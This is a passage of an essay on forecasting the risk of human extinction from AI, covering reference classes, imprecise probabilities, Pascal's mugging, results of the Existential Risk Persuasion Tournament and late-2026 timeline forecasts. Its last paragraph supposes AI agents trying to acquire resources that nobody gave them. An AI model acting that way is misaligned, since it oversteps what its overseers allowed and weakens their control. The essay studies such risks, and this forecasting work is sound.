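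Dependence between layers is a problem for every forecast that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. The argument about unknown layers is narrower, and gives a good reason not to assign 50% by default. All of its figures come from giving 50% to anything unknown, so, as with Laplace's equally possible cases, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A forecaster could instead ask how often something unforeseen has rescued people in past emergencies. That estimate would be rough, but it wouldn't change each time somebody split a category in two.

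### What a decision already implies

Refusing to give a number doesn't postpone the decision. A government that does nothing about a risk has chosen one of its options, and the choice makes sense only if the probability is below some level. A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is higher than

cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk that the precaution removes)

Suppose we value a life at $1 million, so that the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would be a loss of $8 × 10¹⁵. A monitoring programme that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 1 in 80,000. A long halt to AI development that costs $50 trillion and removes half of the risk is worth it only if the probability is above 1.25%.

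With the illustrative 2026 timing, the estimates run from 0.004% to 16%. The monitoring programme passes at every point in that range, so nobody has to agree on a number to justify it. The halt passes only in the upper part of the range, so disagreement about the probability matters to that decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a precise-looking figure would conceal it. The share of the risk removed is just as uncertain. Another reader of their essay pointed out that policymakers need an estimate of what an intervention would change, which a bare probability of doom doesn't provide.

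### Ranges instead of single values

An *imprecise probability* is what philosophers call a range that someone holds in place of a single value. We can define the range by the bets the person would accept. Suppose they would bet on an event at odds that imply a 1% probability and against it at odds that imply 10%, but would take neither side at odds in between. Their imprecise probability is then the range from 1% to 10%.

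When reference classes disagree, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. The range is enough to make a decision if the best choice is the same at both ends. If the best choice differs, the decision-maker needs an extra rule, such as preparing for the worst case or keeping current policy. Those two rules can lead to opposite choices, and the evidence doesn't support one over the other.

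Evidence also doesn't necessarily narrow a range. A likelihood ratio of 10 turns a range of 0.01% to 10% into one of 0.1% to 53%, and the odds at the top are still about 1,100 times the odds at the bottom. To narrow the range, the forecaster needs evidence about which reference class is right.

### High stakes and a low bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

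Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price argues that the managers still had to decide, even though nobody had large statistical trials to draw on. Decision-makers often have only rough, disputed probabilities, and they are still making a choice if they wait for better ones.

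Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. Anyone dismissing the danger would have to be extremely sure of being right, even after accounting for their own chance of error.

This is a good argument for investigating a risk, which is usually cheap. It doesn't establish how much to spend on reducing the risk or how far to restrict people to do so. Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. Both can be right, because it takes much less evidence to justify studying a technology than banning it.

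### Pascal's mugging

Taken too far, the principle leads to absurd results. In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magical powers to kill 10²⁰ people in another universe. If you give this a chance of one in 10¹⁵, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, and you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you still hesitate, he can increase the expected loss by naming a larger number of victims.

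The smallness of the probability isn't what makes this a bad reason to pay. Airlines are right to spend money on risks of one in 10 million, because accident records and known mechanisms support the figure. A tiny probability of vast harm should not decide a choice under these conditions:

- The only evidence for the harm is that somebody has asserted it. Naming a bigger number costs the stranger nothing, so the probability should fall as the number grows.
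- The opposite is just as plausible. Another stranger could threaten the same people if you *do* pay. Hansson objected to some arguments about nanotechnology on the same ground.
- The choice would flip if the probability were a thousand times smaller, and nobody could tell the difference between the two.

Price replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Freitas-Groff agrees, since even the bottom of his range is 1 in 10,000. Price's reply is incomplete on its own because critics dispute how large the probabilities are. Freitas-Groff's reply adds some support from past cases, though the lowest entries in the table above are much closer to the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

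Very large stakes can bring the problem back even when the probability isn't tiny. Some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction, which makes almost any probability of it outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A useful check is to redo the calculation counting only people alive now. The monitoring programme passed that check. A policy that passes only when the loss includes trillions of hypothetical people depends on a view about their value, and its supporters should defend that view openly.

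### What to report

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind a figure, and Freitas-Groff released a spreadsheet so that readers could change his weights. A reader should be able to find the outcome and the dates, what each probability is conditional on, and which evidence is already inside it. The report should also give the classes and their weights, the averaging rule, the result under a different rule, and the input that matters most. If the illustrative 2026 inputs were somebody's real ones, a short version could read:

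As of December 2026, the chance that AGI arrives by 2036 and causes human extinction within fifty years of its arrival is about 3%, with a range from 0.004% to 16%. This is an 80% chance of arrival multiplied by a 3.75% chance of extinction given arrival. The 80% is a judgement that allows for recent AI progress and the possibility that AGI cannot exist. The 3.75% is a weighted arithmetic mean of rates from past cases, with the most weight on extinctions caused by newly capable species. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead would reduce it to 0.032% and the total to 0.03%. The estimate does not include evidence about AI incidents. It depends mainly on which past cases resemble AGI, and nobody has a track record of judging that.

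## Checking the chosen classes against forecasts that have come due

Nobody has a track record of choosing the right past cases for forecasting human extinction from AI, but forecasters have one on shorter-term questions about AI, many of which have been resolved. If one way of using the past has predicted AI progress better than another, forecasters have a reason to prefer it other than liking its estimate of extinction risk.

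### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament produced the 3% and 0.38% figures that Narayanan and Kapoor considered too unreliable for policy. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters and specialists discussed theirs separately. They then joined mixed teams, debated again and submitted revised forecasts. Each team also wrote a summary of its arguments.

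Nobody could score a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. This is weak support for the low figures, because superforecasters did better mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, according to Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute.

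| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

For AI, "extinction" here includes a fall in population to below 5,000. The last row comes from a survey after the tournament, whose respondents had given medians of 0.225% and 2% when not asked to assume that AGI arrives. That assumption reduces the ratio between the two groups' medians only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do.

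Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. They suggest that people looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100.

### What participants wrote about base rates

The team summaries that Hadshar quotes show that the superforecasters had a mixture of reasons for their low figures, and base rates were only one of them. One team called extinction very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but it also cited the logistics of killing nearly everyone. Other arguments relied on claims about how AI works rather than on counts of past cases. Another team argued that people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea would pose no threat to an AI, which would have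 no reason to hunt them down, and several teams reported the view that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough beyond current methods.

Both sides also argued from the past. Sceptics pointed out that experts and enthusiasts had often predicted AI too early, a reference class of predictions much like taw's. Some forecasters who gave higher figures extrapolated from the previous 78 years of growth in processing power. The summaries cover whole teams and are about catastrophe, so they can't show why superforecasters expected slow progress on particular AI tests.

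### The first results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
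| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.7. The four results aren't independent, because a general advance in language models lay behind all of them, so multiplying the ratios to get about 65 in the experts' favour overstates the evidence. Treating the results as a single surprise and using the average probabilities gives a ratio of only 2.5. The right figure is somewhere between these two, and probably nearer the low end.

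Over the full set of questions, the experts also lost their lead and the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. Adjusting all technology forecasts toward faster progress because of the AI results would have made these errors worse.

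Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the typical individual forecaster. They did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule fails when test scores are climbing, so its good average doesn't make it a good rule for AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

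### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The pattern has continued since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

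| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
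| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 he could see that progress had sped up since 2024, but not whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He faced Venn's trade-off between numbers and similarity in choosing a reference class, because the longer record had more data but the shorter one came from conditions more like those of 2026.

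He also misread percentages. When progress multiplies a score by a steady factor, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who instead adds two points each time will badly underestimate the next result.

Todd chose which forecasts to include after seeing the results, and many were his own, which weakens the comparison. His median forecast of $225 billion for the annualised revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 may yet prove too high, though he still expected the result to fall within the range he gave. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The underestimates therefore concern what AI systems can do and how much people pay for them, and forecasters shouldn't assume the same error in forecasts of how AI changes the wider economy.

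### Timing forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now gives some of the shortest published timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

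The group's main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The group took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is a failure for the model, but METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. The likelihood ratio should therefore use the probability of METR *reporting* such an estimate, which it could also have done if the true speed-up were smaller.

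Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer, with a median forecast of 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could make AI research so much more efficient that progress explodes without more computing power. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

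In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give no date for AGI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine when society feels the effects. For instance, AI might greatly speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

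| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI by the end of 2036 | 8% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AGI by 2070 | 13% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |

The superforecasters' 13% comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and covers any cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably large economic change. The four events differ, but Davidson's figure is clearly low beside the two recent ones. Even Erdil's 10–20% for an explosion in the next three years is higher. The gap mostly reflects how much today's forecasters rely on evidence about what AI systems can do, which Davidson deliberately left out.

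### What an early arrival would show

If AGI arrived in 2027, that would count against Davidson's forecast only by comparison with another rule that had made the arrival more probable. Events with a probability of 8% happen about one time in twelve, so the arrival alone would not refute the forecast.

Take the calendar-year version of Davidson's rule, with a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 70 years of failure, it gives AGI a 1 in 370 chance of arriving in 2027. Compare it with a fast rule that gives 50%. The likelihood ratio for an arrival that year is

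0.5 ÷ (1/370) = 185

Someone who had given the fast rule a 5% weight would now give it 91%. If 2027 passed without AGI, the likelihood ratio would favour the slow rule by about 2 to 1, and the fast rule's weight would fall from 5% to 2.6%. One early arrival is therefore much stronger evidence than one more year without AGI.

AGI arriving in 2027 would do much less to settle the choice between reference classes for research. Davidson's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 1 in 120 chance of AGI that year, only about 3 times the chance under the 1/300 version. Both versions give a much lower chance than the fast rule because neither uses evidence about what AI can already do, so an arrival would show that this evidence deserved a large weight.

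### Economic growth as a test

Hanson used past growth modes to suggest that the next one might double the economy every week or two. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At that rate it would double in about 16 years, close to the 15 years Hanson gives for the industrial era. Output per hour worked was only 2.1% higher than a year before (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). Some of the growth came from companies building data centres, which raises GDP whether or not the AI inside them is useful.

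These figures show no sign of a new growth mode. That is strong evidence against anyone who expected one by 2026, but Hanson's table gives no starting date, and someone who expects AGI in 2027 also expects fairly ordinary growth before it. Suppose growth like this had a 99% chance if effects lag far behind ability, and a 95% chance if a new mode is about to begin. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, which is practically no evidence.

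The start of the last mode would also have been hard to notice. In Hanson's table, the industrial economy at first took 58 years to double, which is growth of about 1.2% a year. The farming economy before it grew by about 0.08% a year. Someone comparing two successive years in the 1730s would probably have seen a larger change from a good or bad harvest than from the faster growth.

The XPT used a clearer test: world GDP in some year must exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in five years, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Requiring a new peak rules out recoveries from a slump. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070, while experts gave it 16%. If it happens by then, the likelihood ratio will be about 4 in the experts' favour.

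### Good forecasts of progress and forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so accuracy on AI progress does not yet indicate whose extinction forecasts to trust. This was not a strong test, because it covered about three years and only some of the questions concerned AI. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030, and those on AI are again mostly about the arrival of new capabilities. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

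The extinction forecasts can hardly ever be checked. Superforecasters gave a 99.9999% chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2030, and AI experts gave 99.98%. Humanity's survival until then would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 to 1, and survival until 2100 by only 1.03 to 1. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) names slow feedback and the lack of good short-term proxies as the main difficulties in forecasting existential risk.

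A forecaster can use the results on benchmarks and revenue to revise the chance of AGI arriving. But those results are almost no direct help in deciding whether to compare AGI to newly capable species or to asteroids, because neither class implied anything about FrontierMath scores.

### When to drop or reweight a class

A single bad miss does not justify abandoning a reference class, because any class that gives well-calibrated probabilities will sometimes miss. A run of errors in the same direction is more serious, especially when the outcomes have different causes. The forecasts of AI's mathematics performance, task length and revenue were all too low, which is a good reason to move weight from the pre-2024 trend to the faster one. The forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too high, so this reasoning applies to AI and not to technology in general.

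Revisions can show the same problem. A forecaster who has used all the evidence should expect later revisions to cancel out on average. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), slightly in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), and sharply in November. It may have been reacting too slowly, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

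Another sign is a change in the process that produced the past cases. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this comparison holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Stating the exception in advance is good practice, but it needs a measurable threshold. Without one, people could claim a discontinuity after any new model or deny one indefinitely.

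Sometimes the class only needs more members. In 2022 it was reasonable to point out that people had usually expected AI advances sooner than they came. A forecaster who still uses that class should add the recent predictions that were too late and recalculate how often predictions were too early.

To avoid fitting the classes to the latest news, a forecaster can fix the procedure beforehand:

1. Write down the classes, their weights, and several dated questions on which they disagree, with the probability that each class implies for every answer. The Forecasting Research Institute had its worried and sceptical participants look for such questions about AI risk.
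2. Set dates for reviewing the weights. Once a quarter is reasonable while AI is changing this fast.
3. At each review, multiply each class's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%. Count results that share a cause as one result.
4. If a class needs a new rule for including cases, apply the rule to the old cases as well. Give the revised class a small weight at first, and raise it only for results that come in afterwards.
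5. Keep a few per cent for the possibility that none of the classes is right.

The third step matters a lot. With two classes at 50% each, the XPT's four AI results would raise the class that predicted them better to 72% if they counted as one surprise, and to 98% if they counted as four.

Reference classes for harm need their own forecasting questions. The November timelines are evidence about when AI will arrive, so even if they are alarming, they don't justify giving more weight to the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Before changing that weight, a forecaster should work out what that comparison and its rival each imply about something people will be able to observe, such as how often next year's agents try to get resources that nobody gave them. If both imply the same rate, the result should leave their weights unchanged.
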